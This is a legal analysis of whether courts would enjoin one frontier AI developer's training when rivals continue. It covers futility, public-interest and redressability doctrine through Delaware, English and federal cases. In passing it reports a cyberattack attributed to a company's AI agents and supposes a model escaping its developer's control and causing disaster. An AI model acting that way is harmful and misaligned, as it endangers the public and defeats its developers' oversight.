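# Futility and public-interest defenses against an order stopping one AI developer while rivals keep training

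## What would a court weigh before stopping one AI developer?

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In the autumn of 2026, two state attorneys general and a group of nonprofits asked American courts for injunctions against companies that train frontier AI models, meaning models at least as capable as the best existing ones. A company facing such a request can argue, like any defendant, that it did nothing wrong or that money could repair the damage later. It can also raise two defenses based on the state of the AI industry. The futility defense is that the order would achieve nothing, because competitors will train equivalent models anyway. The public-interest defense is that the order would hurt people outside the lawsuit, for example by delaying useful technology or letting a foreign competitor take the lead.

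Both defenses concern the remedy. A court can agree that a company broke its obligations and still decline to stop it, because an order to stop is an equitable remedy, which judges have discretion to refuse. Equity has its roots in medieval England, where the common-law courts mostly awarded money. People whom money could not help petitioned the king's chancellor, and equity developed in his court, which came to order particular people to act or to refrain from acting.

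Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, still has a separate court of equity, the Court of Chancery. Its judges sit without a jury and hear most disputes about the internal affairs of Delaware corporations. In *NEC Fund VI HE Lender, LLC v. Hecate Holdings LLC*, Chancellor McCormick (2026), the court's presiding judge, wrote that the court can hear a case that raises an equitable claim, requests an equitable remedy, or is sent there by statute. A request to halt a training run is a request for an equitable remedy.

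### Developer A

Developer A is a hypothetical public benefit corporation. The charter of such a for-profit company, the founding document that binds its board, names a public benefit that directors must weigh against stockholders' returns. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this form. A's charter also has an unusual clause that bars the company from training any model above a stated capability level until evaluators have verified a list of safeguards. The board starts training such a model before evaluators have verified the whole list, and stockholders sue in the Court of Chancery to stop it.

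Four rivals, one of them abroad, are training models of about the same capability and are not parties to the suit. An injunction binds only the defendant and those who act in concert with it, so the four will keep training whatever the judge decides about A.

A trial may come only after the training run has finished, so the stockholders will want a preliminary injunction, which holds matters in place until trial. A permanent injunction comes after trial, once the plaintiff has proved the case. In the first days of a dispute, a temporary restraining order can hold matters in place until the judge can hear the motion for a preliminary injunction.

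The wording of the request also matters, because Delaware judges grant mandatory orders much less readily than prohibitory ones. An order to "stop training" is prohibitory, while an order to "complete the safeguards" or "delete the model" would be mandatory because A would have to take a positive step. In *C&J Energy Services, Inc. v. City of Miami General Employees'*, Chief Justice Strine (2014) held for the Delaware Supreme Court that a mandatory injunction needs either findings made after a trial or undisputed facts. The trial judge had delayed a merger vote for 30 days and ordered one of the companies to look for other buyers in the meantime. The Supreme Court reversed, partly because the order took contractual rights away from the other merging company, which nobody had shown to have done anything wrong. A's stockholders therefore do best to ask only for a halt to training and to leave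 A's suppliers' contracts alone.

### Delaware's test and the federal test

To get a preliminary injunction in Delaware, a plaintiff must show a reasonable probability of success on the merits, irreparable harm if the court refuses the order, and a balance of the equities in the plaintiff's favor.

A reasonable probability of success means that the plaintiff will probably prove a right to relief at trial. Irreparable harm is harm that money paid later cannot repair. Speculative injury does not count, and McCormick quotes an earlier decision that excludes "mere apprehension of uncertain damage". Any AI developer's lawyers will want to use that phrase. She also describes an exception that helps plaintiffs, which is that a loss money could in principle repair may still be irreparable if the defendant will be unable to pay. The balance of the equities compares the harm done by granting the order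 with the harm done by refusing it.

*Injunction Junction, Not Our Function* (Brauerman 2012), a practitioner's review of three merger cases, quotes the Chancery rule that a strong showing on one element may make up for a marginal showing on another, although the plaintiff must prove something on each. If A's charter clause is clear and the breach is plain, the stockholders' showing on the other elements can be a little weaker.

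Federal courts use a four-part test, which the US Supreme Court set out for preliminary injunctions in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The first three parts match Delaware's test fairly closely. The fourth requires the plaintiff to show that an injunction is in the public interest. The Court had given a similar list for permanent injunctions in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). In *Musk v. OpenAI*, a federal judge applied a test of this kind in 2025 and refused to block the AI company's restructuring before trial. These decisions do not bind the Court of Chancery when it applies Delaware law, though a Delaware judge may find their reasoning useful.

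The two tests differ less than their number of parts suggests. In the *NEC Fund* case, McCormick, again quoting earlier decisions, wrote that a court of equity must consider harm to "other identified interests" and must avoid doing more harm to the defendants or the public than the injunction would prevent. Delaware courts therefore consider the public when they balance the equities.

| Step | Delaware | Federal courts | Defense that enters here |
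|---|---|---|---|
| Right to sue | Depends on who the plaintiff is and on the claim | Includes redressability: a ruling must be likely to relieve the plaintiff's injury | Futility, in federal court |
| Merits | Reasonable probability of success | Likely success | Neither |
| Irreparable harm | Required | Required | Futility |
| Balance of the equities | Harm to the parties, third parties and the public | Mainly harm to the parties | Futility in both; public interest in Delaware |
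| Public interest | No separate part | Separate part | Public interest |

Futility matters most at the second part of the Delaware test, where the plaintiff has to show harm *if the court refuses the injunction*. If the stockholders fear an accident with a very capable model, the court has to consider how much more likely the accident is if A keeps training than if A stops. A will say that the difference is close to zero, because one of the four rivals will build the same thing in either case. A can make the same argument when the judge balances the equities, since an order that prevents little harm has little benefit to weigh against the burdens it imposes.

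The public-interest defense assumes that the order has an effect and objects to it. The developer can plead this defense alongside futility, but the two are hard to reconcile. If rivals will supply equivalent models at about the same time, the public loses little when the developer stops. If the public would lose a great deal, the developer's run must be adding something that rivals would not supply, and that may include risk. The defenses are consistent if the danger is the same whoever trains the model but the benefits depend on the trainer's nationality or care. The developer would have to prove this with evidence about particular rivals.

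Under Delaware law, a party cannot claim as a hardship that the court is holding it to obligations "for which it specifically bargained", in the words of an older Chancery decision that McCormick cites. Because the charter is A's own, the revenue and technical lead that A would lose by obeying it should carry little weight. Harm to customers or to the country is harder to dismiss on that ground, so A has reason to base its arguments on the public's interests rather than its own.

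### Who sues, and for what harm

Stockholders may sue directly, arguing that the charter is a contract and that its breach injures them, or derivatively, on the company's behalf for harm done to the company. In either case, the harm that counts most naturally is harm to an investment or the breach of a promised limit on what the company may do. A stockholder killed in a global catastrophe would be harmed as a member of the public rather than as a stockholder, and it is unclear how far a corporate suit can take that harm into account.

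The public benefit statute does little to widen the class of plaintiffs. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares, or less in some listed companies, may sue to enforce the directors' duty to weigh the public benefit. The people the benefit is supposed to help have no claim on that basis. The 2% threshold might not apply to A's stockholders if they sue over an express bar in the charter, since that claim differs from one over the duty to weigh, but A would probably raise it.

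A dissenting director is a poor plaintiff. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no stock bring a derivative suit. Such a director could still sue over an injury to the office itself, for instance if colleagues hid the training run from the board. But an order to share the information would cure that injury without stopping the run.

A nonprofit parent is better placed because it holds shares and can argue that the training run damages its charitable mission, for which money is a poor substitute. But a judge might well ask why a parent that can replace A's board needs a court. In the *C&J* case, Strine thought an injunction especially hard to justify where the stockholders could protect themselves "by the simple act of casting a 'no' vote".

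An attorney general can sue without owning shares or relying on a clause in the company's charter. State law allows a public official to sue to end a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In such a case, danger to the public is itself the injury. The Attorney General of California filed this kind of suit against OpenAI in November 2026, after a cyberattack by the company's AI agents (*Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

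The strength of the futility defense depends on who sues and what harm they claim. If the harm is the public's exposure to dangerous models, the defense applies with full force, because rivals can continue that exposure without A. But if the harm is a broken promise in A's charter, only A can commit it, and it ends when A stops. Stockholders can claim this narrower harm, but it may look small beside a claimed loss to the whole country. They will be tempted to argue the broad harm when the judge weighs the equities and the narrow one when A brings up its rivals, and A's lawyers will presumably notice the inconsistency.

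### Has any court ordered a halt?

As of early December 2026, there are no reports of a court ordering a developer to stop frontier training. The publicly known requests for such an order are in Florida and California courts, whose rulings would not bind Delaware courts.

The case closest to Developer A's is in Florida. On September 28, 2026, the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, moved for a temporary injunction against OpenAI in the Highlands County circuit court. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants to stop the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Florida's lawyers stressed that OpenAI's leaders had themselves called for a slowdown: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company would work with states on policies for "the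 entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). That was a statement to the press, but OpenAI could easily develop it into a futility defense. The court does not seem to have ruled on the motion yet.

OpenAI had already voluntarily stopped training its most capable models. Downing (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, dates the pause to the week before the motion, and Walker and Lotz report that the company would resume only with additional safeguards. A voluntary pause makes a court order look less urgent, but it also makes it harder for the company to argue that stopping is unbearable.

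On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits instead asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop five developers at once: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they rely on California's unfair competition law and plead that they were themselves harmed by having to divert resources from other work. Suing the five companies together removes much of the futility objection, though developers abroad remain outside the case. By the next day, no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

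### When the plaintiffs are probably right

From here on, we assume that A's stockholders would probably prove the breach at trial. Several plaintiffs in Delaware have shown that much and still been denied an injunction.

In the 2012 *Delphi Financial* case, which Brauerman describes, the company's charter barred its founder from taking a higher price for his shares than other stockholders received in a sale. He negotiated $53.875 a share for himself and $44.875 for them. The judge thought the stockholders would probably prove a breach but refused to block the sale, because a court could make the founder hand over the excess afterwards and because blocking it could lose the stockholders a price 76% above the market. In *El Paso*, decided a week earlier, the stockholders were likely to prove disloyalty and to suffer irreparable harm. The judge still refused an injunction on the balance of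 the equities, because no other buyer had appeared and the judge feared that an injunction would do more harm than good.

*NEC Fund* is a more recent, non-merger case. The borrower owed its lenders about $120 million and had sent $75 million in settlement money to an affiliate instead of to the lenders' account. It did not dispute that it had breached the loan agreement. McCormick accepted that the borrower might never be able to pay, but still refused the injunction. She doubted that the breach gave the lenders a right to that particular money. She also found that freezing the money would endanger energy projects facing a July 2026 deadline for tax credits, and that transferring it could harm another creditor with a competing claim.

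A's stockholders are better off than these plaintiffs in two respects. Their charter clause forbids what they want stopped, so the remedy matches the right, as it did not in *NEC Fund*. They also have no vote on a training run, whereas the judges in *Delphi* and *El Paso* were reassured that stockholders could vote the deal down. But A's stockholders are worse off in another respect, because the harms weighed against an injunction in those cases were a lost premium and some stalled energy projects, while A will claim that an order against it would set back the whole country.

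## When does a court refuse an order because it would achieve nothing?

The futility defense rests on the old maxim that equity will not do a useless thing. Delaware judges treat it as part of their discretion over remedies. In a dispute between an employer and a former employee over which state's courts should hear their case, the Delaware Court of Chancery explained that a party needs a legal entitlement to get an injunction, but the court must also ask whether it should act.

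The maxim appears in *Walker v. Lamb* (1969), a very short opinion by the Delaware Supreme Court. A person whom the State had fingerprinted and photographed in a criminal case sued to get the records back. The court found no basis for the claim in the cases cited to it. It added that the State had since indicted the person and could take the prints and photographs again.

Corporate law has an unrelated doctrine called "demand futility." Stockholders who want to sue on the company's behalf (a derivative suit) must normally ask the board to act first, and the doctrine excuses them when asking would be pointless. In *Campbell v. Loew's Inc* (1957), the Delaware Court of Chancery excused a demand on the other stockholders because those stockholders had no legal power to fix the problem. A's stockholders may need this doctrine to start such a suit, but it has no bearing on whether an order against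 A would work.

### Too late, impossible or beside the point

An order can be useless because the act is already complete. In *Cottrell v. Pawcatuck Co* (1954), a stockholder asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to block a liquidation while seeking to make a company get back a business it had transferred. The defendants answered that nobody could now undo the deal, so blocking the liquidation would be a "useless act". A could argue something similar if its training run ended before the judge ruled. The stockholders would then have to ask for a different order, such as a bar on releasing the model.

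An order can also be useless because the defendant cannot obey it. The drug company AbbVie asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to make its supplier, Takeda, change a production schedule. After a four-day trial in 2021, the judge refused, even assuming that Takeda had broken its contract and that AbbVie faced irreparable harm. He expected to have to supervise Takeda's operations and hold contempt hearings about whether it could comply. The law firm Potter Anderson's summary, *AbbVie Endocrine Inc. v. Takeda Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*, draws the general rule that equity does not impose an order a party cannot obey. A would struggle to make this argument against a halt, since it controls its own training run. It might make it against an order to finish safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

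A's real argument is that its four rivals will cause the harm anyway. There is little Delaware authority for this. Delaware Litigation's *Permanent injunction denied where it would be ineffective* (2014) describes what is probably the nearest case. An insurer, North River, sought an injunction against Mine Safety, a company it insured, because it feared inconsistent judgments from different courts. The Court of Chancery refused because the injunction would not ultimately have protected North River from that risk. The court also thought it unfair to exclude Mine Safety from litigation that would define its insurance rights.

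In both *Walker* and the North River case, the court had another reason for refusing besides the maxim. *Walker* also differs from A's case because the alternative route was open to the defendant, whereas A's charter closes that route to A but leaves it open to others. Neither case involved competitors, though nuisance and patent cases often do.

English and federal judges have faced a closer parallel in disputes over secrets, where a defendant wants to publish information that is already leaking elsewhere. Their rulings do not bind a Delaware court, and the cases involve freedom of speech, which makes an injunction harder to get than it might be against a training run.

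### Secrets that are already getting out

Peter Wright, a former officer of the British security service MI5, wrote a memoir, *Spycatcher*, and arranged to publish it abroad, where English courts could not stop him. *The Sunday Times* bought the British serial rights and printed its first extract on July 12, 1987, two days before the book came out in the United States. The government already had a temporary injunction against two other newspapers that had reported on the manuscript, and it quickly got one against *The Sunday Times*. According to a chronology in Hansard (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed these injunctions on July 30, when Americans could already buy the book.

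The House of Lords, however, refused permanent injunctions in *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), decided in October 1988. Lord Keith reasoned that "all possible damage to the interest of the Crown has already been done". Hostile intelligence services had the book, and anyone in Britain who wanted a copy could find one. Lord Brightman saw no point in forbidding one newspaper to print what every other newspaper was free to print.

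However, the House of Lords made *The Sunday Times* hand over its profits from the extract of July 12. The paper argued that American publication had been imminent anyway, but Lord Keith replied that this "will not hold water for a moment". He wrote that if one person's coming breach of confidence excused another's, two people who shared a secret could free each other from the duty to keep it by agreeing that both would publish. He thought the government could have obtained an injunction if it had known of the extract in time.

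A's stockholders can use this distinction between a rival who is about to act and one who has already acted. The analogy is imperfect because A's rivals break no promise by training their models. Wright owed the same duty of confidence as the newspaper, so his coming breach was itself a wrong.

Lord Griffiths dissented on the later extracts. He agreed that they would do no significant damage to national security, but would still have stopped *The Sunday Times* from printing them. The paper had encouraged Wright to publish abroad, and Lord Griffiths wanted to make such encouragement unprofitable. He added that the public would not suffer, because readers could turn to other papers. On this view, substitutes make an order easier to justify because it does outsiders little harm. This argument favors A's stockholders, but no other judge in the case adopted it.

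In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Warren of the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin granted the government a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive*, an American magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. The magazine had argued that the information was already public and that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway. Warren accepted that the prediction about other countries might be right. But only five countries had the bomb some 26 years after the first American explosion, and he found that the article could help a medium-sized nation to "by-pass blind alleys" and get it sooner. He wanted to prevent that acceleration, so an order that delayed other countries was useful even if it changed nothing in the long run.

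Warren also compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly blocking publication would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

In June the magazine went back to court with evidence that the information was already public. The government had mistakenly left two classified reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and several publications had since printed pieces about bomb design. Warren kept the injunction in a second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* ruling (1979). He found that the published pieces were speculative and incomplete, and that only Morland's article described all three of the bomb's key ideas accurately and in detail. His reasoning about the library reports was less convincing. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three ideas, and Warren could not tell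 whether foreign agents had read it, but he held that releasing the reports by mistake did not legally make them public.

The injunction did not last. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up the case, and the article ran in November. The magazine had wanted it for the May issue, so the litigation delayed publication by about six months. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right.

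### When each repetition does new harm

In *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the UK Supreme Court considered an injunction that protected more than secrecy. PJS, a married entertainer with young children, learned that a Sunday newspaper planned to report his sexual encounter with two other people. The Court of Appeal granted a temporary injunction, which worked for eleven weeks, until an American magazine named him and the story spread across websites and social media. The Court of Appeal then lifted it, partly because "the court should not make orders which are ineffective".

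The Supreme Court restored the injunction by four votes to one. Lord Neuberger accepted that a claim based only on secrecy would face serious difficulty, because perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the public could already name PJS. But English privacy law also protects people from intrusion, and front-page coverage would cause the family a great deal of new distress even if a determined reader could find the story online. Lord Mance, who gave the main judgment, contrasted this with *Spycatcher*, where the loss of secrecy had been central. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1991 that the *Spycatcher* injunctions were unjustified after July 30, 1987.

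Lord Mance also approved an earlier judge's distinction between leaks before an order and leaks after it. A court may have nothing left to protect if hundreds of thousands of people have already watched a video, but when outsiders spread the information after the court has granted protection, it has a reason not to let them defeat the order.

*State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2018) involved a dangerous technology as well as information. An organization called Defense Distributed wanted to post design files from which a 3D printer can make a plastic gun that metal detectors will probably miss. The federal government had restricted such files since at least 2013, but agreed in a settlement to let them go online. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, and eleven more states joined them. Judge Lasnik of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington,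 in Seattle, ordered the government to keep the restriction in place until the case was over.

Defense Distributed objected that nine of the files were already on the internet. Lasnik answered that it was unclear how easily people could find them, and that nobody had shown the government had approved their release. Many other files were still unpublished, including some that the organization had yet to develop. Its "dogged pursuit" of the right to publish, and the alarm this had caused, also led him to infer that further publication would make a difference. The Cato Institute criticized an earlier restraining order in the case in *Yes, Washington, First Amendment Even Protects Firearm Blueprints*, objecting that the files had been easily available online for years. Lasnik later ruled for the states without a trial, finding that the government had broken federal law, according to the Washington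 State Office of the Attorney General's *Court agrees with AG Ferguson*.

### Before and after a rival has the same model

The judges in these cases disagreed mainly about what was left to protect, and less about the maxim. The British government wanted to keep the contents of *Spycatcher* secret, and once they were public, another extract did no further damage. PJS had also lost most of his secrecy, but each new headline would hurt his family again. In the hydrogen-bomb and gun cases, the judges thought the defendant would add something to what was already available.

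While A's rivals are still training, A is in roughly the position of *The Sunday Times* on July 12. The rivals may well succeed, but they haven't yet, and a few months might matter. Stockholders could point to Warren's reasoning if they had evidence that someone would use those months, for example to finish testing safeguards. Without such evidence, delay is worth less. Warren was also deciding a case about nuclear weapons in which the government was the plaintiff and a statute prohibited the disclosure, advantages that a private stockholder lacks.

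Once a rival has an equivalent model, whether an order would achieve anything depends on what the stockholders fear. They may fear that a model will give anyone who asks the knowledge to build a weapon. In that case, if a rival has published its model's weights, the numbers that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run it, the case looks like *Spycatcher*. If the rival keeps its model on its own servers and blocks dangerous requests, much less has become public. Warren's second ruling also suggests that a loose resemblance between the models is not enough. A would have to show that the rival's model matches its own in the dangerous abilities, which similar scores on general tests would not prove.

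The stockholders may instead fear that the model itself will cause a disaster, perhaps by escaping its developer's control. Each additional model is then more like another headline about PJS. If each of the five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%, falling to about 3.9% if A stops. The order removes nearly all of the risk that A contributes, although most of the total remains. But stopping A would achieve little if all five models shared a flaw that would make them fail together, or if A's absence made the rivals more dangerous.

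A's determination to keep training may count against it, as Defense Distributed's did. Similarly, in one of the privacy cases that Lord Mance approved, the judge thought a newspaper's eagerness to print a story showed that the story was not yet stale. But I would not put much weight on this inference against A.

*The Sunday Times* wanted to serialize a book that anyone could buy. Similarly, a company may compete hard for market share without adding to the danger.

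A rival might also release its model after the judge has ordered A to stop. A would then ask the judge to lift the injunction, and the stockholders would cite British courts' reluctance to let outsiders defeat an order. That reluctance applies poorly to A's case, because the rival would be pursuing its own business rather than trying to undermine the court.

### Redressability in federal court

In federal court, A could bring up its rivals before the judge reached the merits. Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing to sue. Lasnik quoted the test from *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The plaintiff needs a concrete injury traceable to the defendant, rather than to "the independent action of some third party not before the court". It must also be likely, not merely speculative, that a favorable ruling would redress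 the injury. Climate plaintiffs often have trouble meeting this last requirement, called redressability.

Redressability and futility both concern whether a ruling would help the plaintiff. Under redressability, a federal judge who finds that the requested relief would probably not help must dismiss that request, however clear the breach. A judge weighing futility has discretion, and can refuse the injunction but still award money, or grant an order of modest use because the rest of the plaintiff's case is strong.

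In the gun-files case, Judge Lasnik treated standing and irreparable harm as separate questions. He found standing because the states' injury "could be ameliorated, if not avoided entirely", and considered the files already online only when he turned to irreparable harm. The states also had the benefit of a relaxed rule for challenges to an agency's procedures, which required only that the government might reconsider its decision. Stockholders suing a company could not rely on that rule.

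Article III does not bind state courts, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989). The Delaware Court of Chancery's jurisdiction rests on equity and state statutes. Delaware judges require standing only as a matter of self-restraint, but the state's Supreme Court borrowed much of the federal test in *Dover Historical Society v. City of Dover Planning Commission* (2003). A could therefore argue that an order would not redress the stockholders' injury, unless that injury is the charter breach itself.

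## Is it a defense that rivals are doing the same thing?

When many people cause the same harm, a plaintiff can usually get an injunction against one of them without suing the rest. The defendant may be right that the harm will continue, but judges have seldom accepted this as a reason to refuse an order. Most of the case law comes from outside Delaware and does not bind the Court of Chancery.

### One butcher among many

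Maryland's highest court applied the rule in *Woodyear v. Schaefer* (1881). Woodyear owned a flour mill in Baltimore, and Schaefer had a slaughterhouse about a mile upstream. Schaefer admitted letting up to fifteen buckets of cattle blood run into the stream in an average week. Many other slaughterhouses, breweries and soap factories polluted the same water, and the stench made the mill's workers sick. The court ordered the injunction even though it recognized that stopping Schaefer would leave Woodyear with "almost as great a grievance" as before.

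Any of the polluters could have said that his own share was harmless. The court compared them to fifty people who each put one drop of poison in a cup. One drop might do nothing, but all of them together could kill, and it would be wrong to hold nobody responsible. The court said that to end the pollution, "each part in detail must be arrested and removed". Woodyear was entitled to the same order against every other polluter, and if the nuisance continued he might be able to sue the rest together.

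The number of polluters even counted in favor of an injunction, because it made damages a poor remedy. A court could hardly work out how much each polluter owed, so Woodyear might have had to sue again and again for trivial sums.

A plaintiff can sue several polluters together. In *Woodruff v. North Bloomfield Gravel Mining Co* (1883), a federal court in California let a landowner sue several mining companies at once because their debris mixed in the Yuba River and buried land downstream. The Supreme Court of Maryland (1942) later allowed the same kind of joint suit against polluters who had acted independently. The nonprofits that sued five AI developers in San Francisco took a similar approach. But the plaintiff chooses whom to sue, so OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out would be a weak defense under these cases.

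### Infringers and emitters

Patent law has a similar rule: a court can stop one infringer even while others keep selling. In *Pfizer v. Teva Pharmaceuticals* (2005), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld a preliminary injunction against Ranbaxy, a maker of generic drugs. Ranbaxy had objected that other companies were already selling generic versions of the same drug. The patent owner answered that Ranbaxy's sales were far larger than those companies' sales.

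The court in that case presumed that infringement causes irreparable harm. In *Robert Bosch LLC v. Pylon Manufacturing Corp* (2011), it gave up that presumption because of the Supreme Court's *eBay* decision, but kept the rule about other infringers. A federal trial judge in Delaware had refused to stop Pylon from selling windshield wipers that infringed Bosch's patents, partly because Bosch had other competitors. The Federal Circuit reversed, quoting its earlier remark that "picking off one infringer at a time" is consistent with irreparable harm. It reasoned that otherwise the first infringer would escape an injunction by pointing to the others, who would then point to the first because it was still in the market.

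If one developer can avoid an order because its four rivals are training, each rival can avoid one for the same reason, so the argument could protect every frontier developer. A court that accepted it could never stop anyone in an industry where several competitors were doing the same thing, however clear the breach.

The Federal Circuit said, however, that competitors might matter if other facts showed that money could repair the harm. Bosch also had good evidence that an order against Pylon alone would help. Wal-Mart had agreed to sell Bosch's wipers before it switched to Pylon's, so Bosch could plausibly hope to win the account back.

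Massachusetts and others challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency argued that growing emissions from China and India would probably offset any reduction. In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2007) replied that lower American emissions would slow the global increase "no matter what happens elsewhere". The Court noted that American transportation produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide, and it allowed the suit even though regulating new cars would solve only part of the problem.

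The Court also counted the EPA's own conduct against it. The agency supported voluntary programs to reduce emissions, which it presumably would not have done if it thought reductions were useless. A's stockholders could make the same argument about A, because its charter commits it to restraint whether or not others do the same.

But in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Court decided who may sue, not whether a judge should grant an injunction. It gave Massachusetts special treatment because it was a state, and Congress had created a right to challenge the agency's refusal. The facts also differ. The EPA expected China and India to emit more in any case, and did not argue that American cuts would cause the increase. A's rivals, however, might speed up to win the customers that A could no longer serve, and this substitution could cancel some of the benefit of stopping A.

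### The frost bacteria

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, stopped one group of scientists from testing a new technology that others remained free to try. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, had engineered bacteria they hoped would protect crops from frost. In 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a federal agency that funded such research, approved a field test. Three environmental groups and several individuals sued, because federal law required the agency to assess the environmental effects first.

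The agency's scientific advisers had approved the test by 19 votes to none. But the only recorded discussion of what would happen if the bacteria spread was one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal, which said that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The D.C. Circuit held that the agency had ignored what the bacteria might do if they survived, and it upheld an injunction against the test until someone had properly assessed its effects.

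The judges considered the missing assessment itself "a serious, immediate, and irreparable injury", although they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous. This helps A's stockholders, because A's charter also requires a check before the company acts. If the injury is training without the check, A causes it whatever its rivals do.

The order covered few other experimenters, and the appeal reduced that number further. The trial judge's ruling, also called *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), stopped the University's test. It also stopped the NIH from approving releases by any institution that needed its permission because it received NIH money for this kind of research. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order against the University's test but set aside the order against NIH approvals.

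| Experimenter | After the trial court's order, May 1984 | After the appeal, February 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| University of California | Could not run its test | Could not run its test until a proper assessment was complete |
| Other institutions with NIH money for this research | Could not get NIH approval for a release | Could get approval, if the NIH properly considered the environmental effects |
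| Private firms without NIH money | Not covered, even if they asked the NIH for advice | Not covered |

The trial judge left the private firms out because the NIH had no authority over them. The firms could send the NIH their plans for review but did not have to. The environmental groups tried again, and in June 1985 another judge of the same court refused to stop the NIH from reviewing private experiments, according to the trade publication *Pink Sheet*.

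A private firm did run its test first. In November 1985, the EPA (1985) gave Advanced Genetic Sciences, a California company, permits to test similar bacteria on strawberries. The company sprayed its plants on April 24, 1987, according to *Testing The Future*, a science writer's account (Baskin, 1987). Lindow planted his potatoes five days later.

The order stopped the University without preventing the first release, which seems to support the futility defense. But lawsuits, regulators and local opposition had also delayed the company by several seasons, and it was not entirely a rival. According to *The Scientist*'s *Release Also Frees Scientist*, Lindow's laboratory had supplied the company with material.

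Baskin also reports that the scientists found ways around the restrictions. While lawsuits delayed their engineered bacteria, Lindow and the company tested frost-retarding bacteria made with older methods, which were less predictable than genetic engineering but mostly unregulated. The makers of two animal vaccines took their tests overseas. A could cite both examples to argue that a halt would push research toward places and techniques with less supervision.

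The D.C. Circuit noticed, however, that strictness toward the NIH could influence companies that the order did not cover. Many private firms followed the NIH's rules voluntarily, some states and towns required them to, and courts would probably use the rules to judge whether a firm had been careless.

*Heckler* gives A's stockholders only modest support. The University challenged the injunction on several grounds, but the appeal opinion records no argument that companies would release similar bacteria anyway, so the judges never rejected that defense. They were also enforcing a federal statute about government decisions. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a violation of that statute does not by itself justify an injunction, and a plaintiff must now prove irreparable harm in the usual way.

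### What the plaintiff gets back

A can accept all of these decisions and still argue that they don't fit its case, because each plaintiff stood to gain something from stopping one defendant. Woodyear's water would be a little cleaner once Schaefer stopped, Bosch could hope to get Wal-Mart back, and Massachusetts would lose its coast a little more slowly. But a stockholder who wants the world to be safer from advanced AI may gain nothing from stopping A if a rival releases an equivalent model on schedule.

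The other polluters in *Woodyear* and the other infringers in the patent cases were also breaking the law, so the plaintiffs could sue them next. A's charter does not bind its four rivals, so they do A's stockholders no legal wrong by training. The Maryland court expected Woodyear to stop the pollution by suing one polluter at a time, but the stockholders cannot stop the danger that way. The circle in *Bosch* does not arise in the same way either, because there is no second defendant who could cite A's conduct as a defense.

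The poison example has a similar weakness. It shows why each person who adds a drop is responsible, but if fifty drops are fatal, forty-nine probably are too. Stopping one person saves the victim only if someone can also stop enough of the others.

Rivals' continued training is a serious objection to a suit about global safety. The stockholders can reply that A adds some risk of its own, or that a delay would be useful, but they would then need evidence about how close the rivals are and how the rivals would respond. If the stockholders sue over the promise instead, they may not need to prove any of that.

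### Enforcing the promise

Suppose that people invest in a restaurant chain because its charter forbids it to sell alcohol. If the chain starts serving beer, it cannot defend itself by saying that its customers could buy beer next door. The investors wanted to own a business that did not sell alcohol, and only the chain could give them that. They never expected the clause to reduce drinking in town.

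A's stockholders can describe their own clause in this way. They may not want to profit from a model that nobody has verified, or they may think an accident with such a model would ruin the company even if rivals were taking the same risk. Either way, they lose what they bargained for when A starts training, and an order to stop restores it. Money would be a poor substitute, because nobody can calculate what it is worth to own shares in a company that keeps this promise.

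Delaware law gives this argument some support. Its courts treat a corporate charter as a contract among the company's stockholders, and Section 124 of the General Corporation Law lets a stockholder sue to stop a company from doing something it has no power to do. The two sides would probably argue about whether A's clause limits the company's powers or only governs its directors' conduct.

English law has gone further. In *Doherty v Allman* (1878), Lord Cairns said that when people have agreed by contract not to do something, a court of equity need only enforce that agreement with an injunction, without asking which side would suffer more. The remark did not decide the case, because the lease contained no such prohibition and the House of Lords refused an injunction for that reason. But it closely fits A's clause and would leave almost no room for a futility defense.

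Delaware judges have more discretion than that. In *Osborn v. Kemp* (2010), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a court ordering someone to perform a contract must be satisfied that the order would not do more harm than it prevents. The *Delphi* stockholders probably had a good claim under their charter and still got no injunction, although in their case damages could compensate them.

The promise argument is therefore a good answer to the claim that the stockholders suffer no irreparable harm, but it does not settle the balance of the equities. A could argue that the order would greatly harm customers and the country while giving a few investors the satisfaction of seeing a clause obeyed.

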